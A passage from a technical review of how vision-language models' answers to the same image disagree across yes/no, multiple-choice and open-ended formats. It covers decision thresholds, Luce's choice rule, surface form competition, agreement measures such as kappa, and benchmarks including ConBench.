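The VLM answers both yes/no questions correctly only if its threshold lies between the two probabilities, 0.35 and 0.40. A VLM that only slightly prefers the right bird therefore has a narrow range of thresholds that give two correct answers, although it would choose correctly from a list whatever its threshold.

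The best threshold for answering "yes" depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, as Landy explains in the handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory*. If a wrong "yes" and a wrong "no" are equally bad, the best threshold is 0.5. If missing an albatross is about 2.3 times as bad as reporting one that isn't there, the best threshold is 0.3.

The best yes/no answer also depends on how the evaluator chooses the questions. Suppose half of them name the true bird and the other half name one of the other three at random. If the bird is an albatross, the evaluator asks "Is this an albatross?" half of the time. If it is some other bird, the evaluator asks this only one time in six. The question is then evidence for an albatross, and Bayes' rule raises the probability from 0.40 to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.10), or 0.67. In the same way, "Is this a gull?" raises the probability of a gull from 0.35 to 0.62.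 An observer who knew how the test worked should say "yes" to either question, which is the same as saying "yes" whenever the original estimate is above 0.25. Some yes-bias could therefore be a sensible response to the way people write questions, though this calculation doesn't show that VLMs acquire it for that reason.

### What the list changes

The rule for lists is Luce's choice rule, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 as a theory of how people choose. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, states it as follows. Each option *i* has a positive strength *v*, and the probability of choosing it from a set *S* is

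*P*(*i* | *S*) = *v*ᵢ / Σ *v*ⱼ, with the sum over all options *j* in *S*

The ratio between two options' probabilities then stays the same whatever else is on the list, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Here the ratio of albatross to gull is 0.40 to 0.35 with or without the pelican. When the strengths are probabilities of answers that exclude one another, Luce's rule is ordinary conditional probability, with the condition that one of the listed birds is right. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2020) proved a more general link, that a chooser obeys Luce's axiom if and only if it chooses only among the best options and breaks ties between them by a rule of conditioning.

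Leaving the gull off the list raises the albatross's probability from 0.40 to 0.62 (0.40 / 0.65), although the image is the same. If the albatross is left off instead, the gull gets 0.58, more than the albatross had on the full list. So a high probability for the chosen option is poor evidence that the list included the right answer, and an evaluator can't treat it as the VLM's confidence in what the image shows.

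Luce's rule has a well-known weakness with near-duplicates, which Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) trace to an objection by the economist Gérard Debreu in 1960. If a traveller is equally likely to choose either option from any two of a yellow bus, a red bus and a train, Luce's rule gives each a third when all three are available. Adding a second bus that differs only in colour therefore cuts the train's share from a half to a third. "Albatross" and "mollymawk" on the same list would be like the two buses. Evaluators try to keep such pairs off the list, but they have no such control over a VLM's open-ended answers.

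### Several names for one bird

The split that produced "gull" is an example of surface form competition, a term from Holtzman, West and colleagues' *Surface Form Competition* (2021), which studied two early text-only language models, GPT-2 and GPT-3. Researchers often tested such models on multiple-choice questions by leaving the options out of the prompt and comparing the probability the model gave each one as a continuation. In one example, the question was what a person who wants to be submerged in water should use, and the only sensible option was "whirlpool bath". A language model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", which means nearly the same thing but isn't an option. That leaves less for "whirlpool bath", so another option, "puddle", can get a higher probability.

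They tested only the scoring of given options and left generation to future work, so applying the idea to free answers goes beyond their evidence. The arithmetic is the same, however, and the split doesn't have to be even. "Gull" becomes the most likely answer once other names for the albatross take more than an eighth of its probability. If the VLM also splits the gull's share evenly between "gull" and "seagull", each gets 0.175, and a name for the albatross is again the most likely answer.

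Holtzman and colleagues suspected that the same competition makes uncertain models give very general answers. The four probabilities illustrate how this could happen. Suppose the VLM would write "seabird" half of the time, whichever of the four birds it identified. "Seabird" then has a probability of 0.50, while "albatross" has at most 0.20. The VLM would write "seabird" even though it could choose the albatross from a list.

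Competition matters less if the VLM samples its reply according to the probabilities. With the even split, it would give one of the albatross's two names 40% of the time. A search for "albatross" would find only half of these replies.

### Measuring and removing the competition

The obvious remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the names for each bird, but nobody has a complete list of them. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, found a way to tell when the missing names can't matter. If the probability that falls on none of the options is smaller than the top option's lead over the runner-up, splitting probability among names can't have changed the winner, even if all the missing probability belonged to other names for the runner-up. In the example, the strings "albatross", "gull", "gannet"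 and "pelican" have probabilities of 0.20, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10. The remaining 0.20 is larger than the gull's lead of 0.15, so the split could have changed the answer, and it did.

Putting the options in the prompt nearly removes the problem. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, Wiegreffe and colleagues found that six language models gave the options almost no probability when the prompt contained neither the question nor the list of options. With the list alone, the average rose to 67%. Adding the question raised it by only three more points but raised accuracy by twelve. A model therefore gets the wording of its answer mainly from the list and uses the question to choose among the options. When models trained to follow instructions were given a lettered list and two worked examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of their answers. In VLMs trained in this way, competition should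 therefore matter far more for open-ended questions than for multiple-choice ones.

Accuracy didn't always rise with the probability of the options. Two of the six models, GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, did best when the prompt didn't list the options. Luce's rule can't explain this, because it only rescales the probabilities and leaves their order unchanged. Listing the options must have changed which one these models gave the highest probability.

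Holtzman and colleagues proposed a different correction, dividing each option's probability by its probability without the question. Zhang, Unell and colleagues later did much the same with LLaVA's class names. A rare name like "whirlpool bath" then no longer loses just because it is rare. Across eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3, Holtzman and colleagues' correction scored best or tied for best on at least 62% of the datasets.

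Holtzman and colleagues' claim that competition was the main reason for these gains is less certain. Their test used questions such as whether a bar closed because it was crowded or because it was 3 AM. They reversed the sentences and measured which cause made "the bar closed" more probable, so that the same string was scored each time and had no competitors. This raised average accuracy across the eight models from 71.9% to 72.7%, though three models did worse. Applying the correction to the original sentences raised the average to 74.8%. The correction probably does more than undo competition, although Holtzman and colleagues note that the reversed sentences may also have been less natural.

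### Equal sensitivity, unequal accuracy

In signal detection theory, a similar point applies to accuracy over many photographs rather than one. An unbiased observer with a sensitivity (*d′*) of 2 answers 84% of yes/no questions correctly.

When the observer sees both names, it can choose the one with more evidence. On average, the correct name leads by 2 standard deviations of the evidence for a single name. If the evidence for each name varies independently, the difference has a standard deviation of √2 in the same units, so the observer is right in Φ(2/√2), or 92%, of cases. Yes/no accuracy is eight points lower because the observer has to compare one noisy quantity with a fixed threshold. Any bias toward yes or no increases the gap, since it lowers only the yes/no accuracy.

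The 92% depends on the assumption of independence, which fits the experiments that Landy describes, where people compare two separate stimuli. A VLM judges both names against the same photograph. For evidence with a correlation of *r*, a formula that Yellott gives for this kind of comparison becomes

accuracy = Φ(*d′* / √(2 − 2*r*))

If evidence for a gull counts equally against an albatross, *r* is −1 and the advantage disappears, leaving accuracy at 84%. If a clear photograph strengthens the evidence for both names, *r* is positive, and when *r* is 0.5, accuracy reaches 98%. Results from people are also mixed. Langley (2006), in *d' is not appropriate for contrasting yes-no and forced-choice recognition*, reports that detection studies confirm the predicted advantage, but that the prediction sometimes fails when people have to tell two things apart.

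More options reduce the advantage. With three independent and equally tempting distractors, the same observer chooses correctly 82% of the time, slightly less often than it answers yes/no questions correctly. The scores still differ after correcting for guessing, at 68% for yes/no, 84% for two options and 76% for four. Corrected scores can therefore differ by 16 points between formats even when the ability to tell the birds apart is the same (*d′* = 2).

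### Which disagreements contradict a single estimate

Only some combinations of answers could come from one coherent set of probabilities. The table applies if two labels cannot both be correct unless one is a category containing the other, the VLM uses the same threshold for every yes/no question, and it always picks the most probable answer instead of sampling.

| Answers about one photograph | Possible with one estimate? | Reason |
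|---|---|---|
| "No" to albatross, but albatross chosen from a list | Yes | The highest probability can be below the threshold |
| "Yes" to both albatross and gull | Only with a threshold below 0.5 | Two exclusive labels can't both exceed 0.5 |
| Albatross chosen from a list, but "gull" written | Yes | Several names can share the albatross's probability |
| "Yes" to gull and "no" to albatross, but albatross chosen from a list with both | No | The yes/no answers rank gull higher, and the choice ranks albatross higher |
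| Albatross chosen from four options, but gull chosen from the same four in another order | No | The order contains no information about the bird |
| "Yes" to albatross, but "no" to bird | No | Every albatross is a bird |

These verdicts depend on the assumptions. If the idealised VLM samples from its four probabilities and is asked the same multiple-choice question twice, its two answers will differ more than two-thirds of the time. One contradictory pair then shows nothing, and the evaluator has to repeat the questions or switch sampling off. Zhu and colleagues found that answers changed with option order even with sampling off, which a single fixed estimate can't explain.

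An evaluator can explain almost any open-ended answer by assuming a convenient split of probability between different names for the same thing, so these answers can hardly ever contradict the idea that one set of probabilities lies behind all three formats. The explanation therefore has little value until someone measures the split, for instance by sampling many replies and adding up those that mean the same. Wiegreffe and colleagues consider such estimates noisy.

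Comparing the probabilities directly is a stricter test, and it doesn't depend on where the threshold is. If a VLM uses a single estimate of which bird is shown, the birds with a higher probability of "yes" should also be the ones it is more likely to write, apart from differences in naming. *RankAlign* (2025) measures this agreement in text-only language models by correlating the two sets of scores over many candidate answers.

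### How far language models depart from one estimate

Language models often give probabilities that break the rules a single estimate would have to follow. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) studied Jev, a model that returns probabilities over "yes" and "no" or over a list of options. For the same label, its yes/no and multiple-choice probabilities differed by 0.09 on average. A difference of that size would be enough to reverse the order of the albatross and the gull, whose probabilities are 0.05 apart. When three labels covered all the possibilities, the "yes" probabilities from three separate questions added up to 1.14 on average instead of 1.

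Anyone who bet according to such numbers would be certain to lose money. If each label's probability were the dollar price of a ticket that pays $1 if the label is right, the full set of tickets would cost $1.14, and exactly one would pay. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measure incoherence by the largest guaranteed loss of this kind. They found substantial incoherence in language models' forecasts of stock returns, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold.

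Models also violate independence of irrelevant alternatives. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026), every option added to Jev's lists shifted the odds between the right answer and a rival by more than random variation could explain. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) illustrates the problem with a survey question about the importance of family. With the full list, a model might give "very important" 84% and "not very important" 7%. If "not at all important", which had very little probability, is removed, the figures might become 75% and 15%. The ratio falls from 12 to 5, whereas Luce's rule would keep it at 12. The models in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) followed independence of irrelevant alternatives least of six principles of rational choice.

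Good accuracy does not guarantee coherence. In *JevBench* (2026), models scored lowest on the tests of whether the "yes" probabilities for a question and its negation add up to one. Fourteen of its models had accuracies between 82% and 89%, but their coherence scores ranged from 64 to 84 out of 100. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier language models and found that persistent incoherence on a question was still a sign that the answer was wrong.

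These results are for text, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to photographs, but the reason to expect departures does. A VLM processes the words of the question together with the image, and the word "gull" in a prompt may change which parts of the bird the model attends to or how it weighs them. The estimate behind "Is this a gull?" could then differ from the one behind "What bird is this?" before any threshold or naming rule applies. If a model answers "no" to albatross and then picks albatross from a list, its estimate may have changed, or it may have applied different rules to the same estimate. The answers would look the same either way, so researchers have to look inside the model or intervene on it to tell which happened.

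## Measuring agreement between formats on the same image

Suppose a VLM answers 80 of 100 multiple-choice questions about bird photographs correctly, and 60 of 100 open-ended questions about the same photographs. The 20-point gap doesn't show how often its two answers about one photograph conflict. If the 60 photographs it names correctly are all among the 80, it gives one right and one wrong answer for 20 photographs. If the two sets overlap as little as possible, it does so for 60. If it instead answered 70 correctly in each format, there would be no gap, but the number of such photographs could still be anywhere from 0 to 60.

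An evaluator therefore has to compare the answers photograph by photograph. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the accuracies in two formats and *q* the share of images with right answers in both. Papers use four measures:

- **All formats correct** is *q* itself, or its equivalent for three formats.
- **Pairwise agreement** is the share of images with two right or two wrong answers, 1 − *p*₁ − *p*₂ + 2*q*. The remaining images have conflicting answers.
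- **One-sided inconsistency** takes the images with a right answer in one format and gives the share of them with a wrong answer in the other, 1 − *q*/*p*₁.
- **Chance-corrected agreement**, or κ, compares pairwise agreement with the level that unrelated errors would produce.

These are their values for the bird photographs:

| | Most overlap | Unrelated errors | Least overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
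| Both right | 60% | 48% | 40% |
| Pairwise agreement | 80% | 56% | 40% |
| Conflicting answers | 20% | 44% | 60% |
| Multiple-choice wrong, when open-ended is right | 0% | 20% | 33% |
| Open-ended wrong, when multiple-choice is right | 25% | 40% | 50% |
| κ | 0.55 | 0 | −0.36 |

One-sided inconsistency is measured only on the questions a model answers correctly in one format, so the result depends on which format that is. *Tinted Frames* starts from correct open-ended answers, which leaves out every photograph that a model recognises only when given a list of options.

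### Correcting agreement for chance

Two formats with high accuracy must agree often, even if their errors are unrelated. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) gives the example of two independent observers who are each right 95% of the time. They agree in 90.5% of cases.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted a correction from the social sciences, Cohen's κ, to test whether people and image classifiers make mistakes on the same pictures. The same formula works for two formats of one model:

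κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂), the chance that two unrelated answers are both right or both wrong. κ is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when both formats fail on exactly the same images.

κ still depends on accuracy after the correction. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that κ is always 0 if exactly one of the two accuracies is perfect, and undefined if both are. κ also can't reach 1 when the accuracies differ. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) proves that if they differ by *d*, κ is at most (1 − *d*)²/(1 + *d*²). This limit is 0.62 for any 20-point gap, but for accuracies of 80% and 60% the highest possible κ is 0.55.

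In *BLEnD-Vis* (2025), a benchmark of cultural knowledge, which model looks more consistent depends on the measure. The benchmark asks multiple-choice questions once in text alone and once with an image. GPT-4o's two answers agreed in 66.3% of cases and Qwen2.5-VL-32B's in 63.8%. But GPT-4o was also more accurate, which raises the agreement expected by chance. κ corrects for this and, calculated from the published accuracies, is 0.13 for GPT-4o and 0.19 for Qwen.

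The agreement figures in *BLEnD-Vis* are supposed to count matching predictions, but they equal the share of questions with two right or two wrong answers. Unless the models always repeated the same wrong option, the figures count some pairs of different wrong answers, such as "gull" and "pelican", as agreement. To find out whether a model sticks to its answer, an evaluator has to compare the answers themselves, not just whether they are right.

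A positive κ also doesn't show that the model uses one estimate to answer both formats. A blurred photograph or a wrong label can make both answers count as wrong, even if the model reaches them separately. Geirhos and colleagues found that different image classifiers made more similar errors than different people did. It would therefore be useful to also measure κ between two models in the same format. If it is as high as κ between two formats of the same model, the shared errors may reflect only which photographs are hard.

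### ConBench

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues built the first benchmark for comparing a VLM's answers across formats, ConBench, in 2024. They chose 1,000 images from four existing benchmarks, avoiding datasets that VLMs commonly train on and requiring more than three objects in the foreground. Each image came with a yes/no or multiple-choice question. They kept it, had ChatGPT or GPT-4 write versions in the other formats, and checked the results by hand. Every image thus has three scored questions:

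1. A yes/no question. Half of these have the answer "no".
2. A multiple-choice question with the right answer equally often in each of the four positions.
3. A short free-answer question that prescribes the form of the answer, for instance a fraction or the name of a city. A program compares the reply with the label letter by letter and accepts close matches.

A fourth prompt asks for a description of the image and has no recorded answer. A model gets a point only if it answers all three scored questions about an image correctly. Half of the benchmark tests what Zhang, Xiao and colleagues call sensation, such as counting, recognising colours and reading text. The rest tests reasoning and specialist knowledge.

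The 14 models tested are all old now. The table shows results on the sensation questions for five of them, in per cent. The last two columns are calculated from the accuracies. They give the share of images a model would get right in all three formats if its errors were unrelated, and the highest share possible.

| Model | Yes/no | Multiple-choice | Free answer | All three right | If unrelated | Maximum |
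|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.2 | 79.4 | 64.4 | 55.0 | 45.6 | 64.4 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 86.4 | 80.7 | 65.4 | 56.3 | 45.6 | 65.4 |
| InternVL-v1.2P-40B | 83.7 | 83.2 | 66.6 | 53.4 | 46.4 | 66.6 |
| Gemini Ultra | 78.9 | 78.6 | 66.3 | 50.3 | 41.1 | 66.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 79.3 | 56.8 | 44.3 | 28.3 | 20.0 | 44.3 |

GPT-4o answered correctly in all three formats on 55.0% of the images. Given its accuracies of 89.2%, 79.4% and 64.4% in the individual formats, this share had to be between 33.0% and 64.4%. It would be lowest if the errors were spread over as many images as possible (89.2 + 79.4 + 64.4 − 200), and it can't exceed the accuracy in the hardest format. If errors in different formats were unrelated, the share would be 45.6%. The actual share is halfway between that figure and the maximum, so GPT-4o's errors in different formats tended to fall on the same images, but far from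 always.

These four numbers also put bounds on how often GPT-4o contradicted itself. It got at least one question wrong on 45.0% of the images. It got all three wrong on at most 10.8%, because it answered only 10.8% of the yes/no questions incorrectly. It therefore gave a mixture of right and wrong answers on between 34% and 45% of the images.

The one-sided measure varies widely depending on which format it starts from. When GPT-4o's open-ended answer was right, at least one of its other two answers was wrong in 14.6% of cases. The figure was 30.7% when the multiple-choice answer was right and 38.3% when the yes/no answer was right. A paper that reports only one of these figures needs to state which format it started from.

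Across the whole benchmark, Qwen-VL-Max got all three questions right on 37.0% of images and GPT-4o on 35.7%. However, weighting GPT-4o's scores for the three abilities by their stated shares of the benchmark gives 40.3% rather than the reported 35.7%, so Qwen-VL-Max's 1.3-point lead shouldn't count for much.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls as the number of possible answers grows. The raw scores support this in nearly every case, but much of the drop comes from guessing. After the correction for guessing, ten of the 14 models score higher on multiple-choice than on yes/no sensation questions. Only GPT-4o and MiniGemini-13B still score lower at each step from yes/no to multiple-choice to free answers.

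### Captions and repeated mistakes

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues also compared the three answers with the model's own description of the image. They gave GPT-4 the description as a reading passage, together with a question and the model's answer, and asked whether the answer was correct according to the passage. In a sample they checked by hand, 95% of GPT-4's verdicts were right.

GPT-4o's descriptions supported 58.0% of its yes/no answers, 62.5% of its multiple-choice answers and 66.1% of its free answers. Eleven of the 14 models showed the same order. The unsupported share probably overstates how often the models contradicted themselves, because the judge had to reply "yes" or "no" even when a description neither supported nor contradicted the answer, as with "a large bird over the sea" and "albatross".

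More accurate models gave answers that matched their descriptions more often, with correlations between accuracy and agreement of 0.87 to 0.95 depending on the format. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since an accurate answer and an accurate description must agree. At the same yes/no accuracy, closed models' answers matched their descriptions somewhat more often than open models' answers did.

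The models gave the same wrong answer in the multiple-choice and free-answer formats on at most 0.5% of images. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models lack a uniform understanding of the image when they fail.

But a match was often impossible. If a VLM calls the albatross a gannet in its open-ended answer, it can't repeat that mistake when the options are gull, pelican, albatross and cormorant. The scoring program can also miss a match if the model words its mistake differently. A fairer test would put the model's wrong answer among the options and check whether the model chooses it again.

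### A score for logical consistency

ConBench needs labels, and it doesn't check whether a model rejects the wrong options. Gu, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs*, propose a score that needs no labels and does check this. It compares a multiple-choice question with separate yes/no questions about each option:

1. Ask the multiple-choice question and record the probability of each option, *P*ₘ.
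2. Ask about each option separately, for instance "Is albatross the answer to this question?", and record the probability of "yes", *P*ᵧ.
3. For each option *k*, find the other option with the highest probability of "yes" and subtract that probability from 1. The result, *R*(*k*), measures how firmly the model rejects the strongest competitor.
4. Combine the yes/no results: *J*(*k*) = √(*P*ᵧ(*k*) × *R*(*k*)).
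5. The score is the highest value of √(*P*ₘ(*k*) × *J*(*k*)) among the options.

Gu and colleagues' Vision-Language Logical Consistency Metric is close to 1 if the model confidently chooses an option, confirms it when asked about it separately, and rejects all the others.

A model can get a low score without contradicting itself. The idealised VLM gives albatross 0.40, gull 0.35, gannet 0.15 and pelican 0.10. If it uses exactly the same probabilities in both formats, then for the albatross *R* is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65, *J* is √(0.40 × 0.65) = 0.51, and the score is √(0.40 × 0.51), or about 0.45.

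Now suppose another VLM chooses "albatross" from the list with a probability of 0.9. When asked about each bird separately, it gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for the albatross, 0.6 for the gull and less for the other two. It accepts two birds that can't both be right, but *J* is 0.60 and the score is 0.73. The metric therefore penalises uncertainty as well as contradiction, so a model that gives confident but contradictory answers can score higher than one whose answers are consistent but uncertain.

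Gu and colleagues tested 11 open models, the newest from 2025. They report both the score and a joint yes/no accuracy, which is the share of questions for which *J* is above 0.5 for the right option. The table gives their results on 1,009 multiple-choice questions from ConBench and, for comparison, the score on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions.

| Model | Multiple-choice accuracy | Joint yes/no accuracy | Consistency score | Score on MMMU |
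|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 76.5% | 21.4% | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 74.5% | 18.8% | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.5% | 39.2% | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 72.1% | 21.8% | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 71.8% | 16.6% | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| InternVL3-8B | 71.5% | 44.2% | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 70.8% | 46.2% | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| InternVL2-8B | 64.5% | 28.1% | 0.31 | 0.16 |
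| Qwen-VL-7B-Chat | 56.9% | 28.8% | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 53.0% | 13.4% | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 46.8% | 27.3% | 0.22 | 0.21 |

Gu and colleagues conclude that consistency is far lower than accuracy. Part of the gap between the first two columns arises because four yes/no answers offer more chances to fail than one choice. The unbiased observer with a *d′* of 2 is right on 82% of four-option questions and 84% of yes/no questions. If its errors are independent, it gets four yes/no questions in a row right only half of the time, a drop of 32 points without any inconsistency. Gemma-3's drop of 25 points is smaller than this, but Qwen3-VL's drop of 55 points is much larger and suggests a difference between the formats.

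The rule for joint accuracy is also less strict than it sounds. The VLM that accepts both the albatross and the gull would pass, because its *J* is 0.60.

Yes-bias probably explains part of the low scores. Gu and colleagues sorted the sets of yes/no answers by whether the model confirmed no option, exactly one, or several. Models with higher consistency scores tended to confirm several options less often. The wording of the prompt may matter too, since in the yes/no format for MMMU the model must also state the probability that it is correct. Models may differ in how they state probabilities as well as in what they recognise.

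The score seems more useful for identifying answers that are likely to be correct. Gu and colleagues selected answers with both *P*ₘ and *J* above 0.5, and more than 80% of these were correct for models with an average score above 0.3. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that a biased model can still be consistently wrong.

### Asking a model about its own answer

If a VLM writes "gull" for a photo of an albatross, an evaluator can then ask it "Is this a gull?" Answering "yes" would be wrong but consistent, while answering "no" would contradict its first answer. This check needs no label, and it always tests the answer the model gave, which a fixed list of options may omit.

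*CAST*, a 2025 test by Dagan, Loginova and Batra, used 100 pairs of similar photographs with detailed descriptions written by people. (It is unrelated to the hallucination remedy of the same name.) Each of nine VLMs listed similarities between the two scenes in a pair, such as "Both tubs are white", and then judged whether each of its own statements was true. The models saw the photographs, the descriptions or both, and the material could differ between the two steps.

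The albatross example most closely matches the condition in which a model saw the photographs both times. In that condition, the models confirmed 69% to 93% of their first three statements. GPT-4o-mini confirmed 90% of its first three and 99% of the statements it listed first, so its contradictions came mostly from the second and third.

When the models wrote statements from the photographs and judged them from the descriptions, agreement was usually lower than when both steps used the same material. MiniCPM-V 2 fell from 91% to 50%. Some of that drop does not reflect contradictions, because a description may leave out something visible in the photograph. Without the same-material results as a baseline, the whole difference between 50% and 100% would look like an effect of switching from pictures to text.

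A model that always confirms its statements would get 100% in this test, as the paper acknowledges. LLaVA-1.5 confirmed 91% of its statements when given the photographs, but it has a strong yes-bias on some yes/no tests, so the figure is hard to interpret. The evaluator could correct for this by also asking about answers the model did not give. If the model answered "gull", its replies to "Is this a gull?" and "Is this a pelican?" would show whether it confirms its own answer more readily than another one.

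Zhang, Xiao and colleagues used a similar check to improve descriptions. When a model gave an informative word in its description a probability below 0.85, they asked it a yes/no question about that word, then showed it the question and its answer and asked for a new description. For LLaVA-NeXT-34B, the share of answers that matched the description rose from 48.3% to 57.4%. Almost all the gain was in yes/no answers, which went from 46.0% to 69.1%, while the share for free answers fell slightly, from 46.8% to 45.7%. Better agreement with the model's own yes/no answers doesn't necessarily mean the new descriptions were more accurate.

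Contradictions can also occur within a single reply. *LIVE* prompts the model to answer "yes" or "no" first and then explain. In one case, Qwen3-VL-32B was asked whether any of several pictures showed uniforms on display in a museum. It answered "no", then described the museum display in one of the pictures.

### How much conflict is noise

If a VLM samples its replies and is right 70% of the time on the albatross photograph in both formats, its answers in the two formats will conflict in 42% of cases (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), even though the format makes no difference. A conflict rate between formats therefore means little until the evaluator has repeated the questions within each format to measure how often answers conflict through sampling alone.

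The comparison has a simple form. For one photograph, let *a* be the probability of a right answer in one format and *b* in the other. The answers conflict with a probability of *a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*) between formats, and of 2*a*(1 − *a*) or 2*b*(1 − *b*) within one. If the replies are independent samples, then

conflict between formats − average conflict within formats = (*a* − *b*)²

If the chance of a right answer is *a* = 0.9 in one format and *b* = 0.4 in the other, two answers conflict 58% of the time when they come from different formats and, on average, 33% of the time when they come from the same format. Changing the format therefore adds 25 percentage points of conflict. Averaged over many photographs, this added conflict is zero only if the chance of a right answer is the same in both formats for every photograph.

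One-sided measures need a baseline even more, because they select questions the model answered correctly once, and some of those answers were lucky. In the example with 70% accuracy, 30% of the right answers would be wrong on a second attempt in the same format. A measure that counts a failure in either of two other formats also gives the model two chances to fail, so its baseline should include two repeats of the original format.

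Random sampling adds more noise for some models than for others. *LIVE* raised the temperature, which controls how random the replies are, from 0 to 1. Average accuracy fell by almost ten points for Mantis-8B and LLaVA-OneVision, but changed by at most 0.3 points for GPT-4o and two Qwen3-VL models.

With sampling off, an exact repeat always gives the same answer, so the baseline disagreement would be zero. The evaluator then has to vary something that shouldn't matter, such as the wording or the order of the options.

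In *MM-R³*, Chou, Chandhok and colleagues (2024) measured consistency within one format by having GPT-3.5 reword each question three times. They found that more accurate models were not always more consistent. When people checked 300 of the rewordings, 93% had the same meaning as the original, so a few of the inconsistent responses could be correct answers to a question whose meaning had changed.

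Grading open-ended answers adds noise. Piercy and colleagues had two LLM judges mark the same answers to video questions as right or wrong, and the scores differed by up to 11.9 points. Running a second judge on the same replies would show how many conflicts between formats depend on the grading.

The margin of error also has to account for several questions sharing an image. Piercy and colleagues estimated theirs by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole videos, each with all its questions, instead of single questions. An evaluator using label-based questions would sample whole photographs in the same way.

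### Whether model rankings survive a change of format

Conflicts on single images wouldn't matter much for choosing between models if the same models came out ahead in every format. ConBench can test this, because all 14 models answered three questions about the same images. Kendall's τ, which would be 1 for identical rankings, can be calculated from the published accuracies on the sensation questions:

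| Formats compared | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| Yes/no and multiple-choice | 0.27 |
| Yes/no and free answer | 0.36 |
| Multiple-choice and free answer | 0.43 |

The rankings are only loosely related. Gemini Ultra was last of the 14 models on yes/no questions and second on open-ended ones. Chance contributes to such reversals because the yes/no accuracies are close together, all between 78.9% and 89.2%. If each is based on about 500 questions, as the benchmark's design implies, its standard error is nearly two percentage points.

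The results of Gu and colleagues vary more. Across their 11 models, τ between multiple-choice accuracy and joint yes/no accuracy is 0.38 on MMMU but −0.05 on ConBench. On ConBench, how well a model ranks at choosing from a list is almost unrelated to how well it ranks when asked about each option separately.

Rosenthal and colleagues found that τ between multiple-choice and open-ended rankings ranged from 0.09 to 0.67. They also gave each model its own open-ended answer along with the options, but this didn't consistently restore the original multiple-choice ranking, so the models' open-ended answers do not fully determine which options they choose.

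Zhang, Su and colleagues used AutoConverter to turn open-ended questions from three datasets into multiple-choice ones. When a language model graded the open-ended answers, scores in the two formats correlated at 0.85, 0.71 and 0.97, which is evidence that scores can carry over between formats. When a fixed rule graded the same answers, its scores correlated with the language model's at only 0.09, 0.19 and 0.00, so the grading method mattered far more here than the format.

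These correlations can't be compared directly with τ. A few models that score much better or worse than the rest can make the correlation between scores high, even if the other models change order between formats. Changing the format is therefore unlikely to reverse a large difference between two models, but a lead of a few points in one format is weak evidence of a lead in another.

*LIVE* tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL, in several formats, but its results don't show whether a model's answers agree across formats on the same image. It uses different questions for the multiple-choice and open-ended formats, so a model's two scores could differ because of the questions rather than the format. It also reports these scores only as averages over six kinds of task, so readers can't compare a model's answers image by image.

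## Experiments on why the formats disagree

A VLM can answer "gull" to an open-ended question but pick "albatross" from a list. It may have needed the list to find the name, or the list may have given the answer away or changed which parts of the photograph the model used. To test these explanations, researchers have shown the options later, removed the image and altered the model's attention.

### Showing the options later

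Piercy and colleagues tested whether answer options help a model look for evidence or only help it answer. They used agents, models that work through a long video in steps, choosing which clips to search and which frames to inspect. An agent told at the start that a bird is a gull, a pelican, an albatross or a cormorant can look for close-ups of the bill. Without the list, it has to guess which details will matter.

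Their method, option-delayed replay, works like this:

1. Ask the question without options and save the agent's state after every step.
2. Restore the state from halfway through this run, reveal the options, and let the agent continue.
3. Restore the state from the end of the run, reveal the options, and make the agent choose one without searching any further.
4. Compare both results with an ordinary run, in which the agent has the options from the start.

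As a further comparison, a language model matched each free answer to the closest option. It received the question and the options but not the video, and it could output that no option fitted.

The experiment covered three agents and six video benchmarks. The table shows the percentage accuracy of Gaia, a proprietary agent. The open-ended column has two values because two LLM judges rated the same answers from 0 to 100. An answer counted as right if it was rated at least 80.

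| Benchmark | Options from the start | Options halfway | Options at the last step | Free answer matched to an option | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 85.5 | 85.1 | 85.5 | 78.4 | 55.5 / 55.2 |
| EgoSchema | 81.0 | 80.2 | 80.8 | 72.8 | 18.2 / 24.2 |
| LVBench | 82.3 | 81.1 | 79.2 | 67.8 | 58.7 / 53.3 |
| QBench-Video | 68.3 | 68.1 | 65.6 | 60.8 | 51.6 / 55.2 |
| Perception Test | 80.6 | 81.1 | 78.9 | 73.6 | 64.1 / 70.9 |
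| Video-MME v2 | 67.8 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 47.2 | 41.6 / 35.6 |

Gaia and the other two agents did almost as well when they saw the options only after they had finished searching as they did on ordinary multiple-choice questions. The difference in accuracy was within 3.4 points in all 18 combinations of agent and benchmark. Options therefore raise scores mainly by helping agents answer, and hardly at all by guiding their search.

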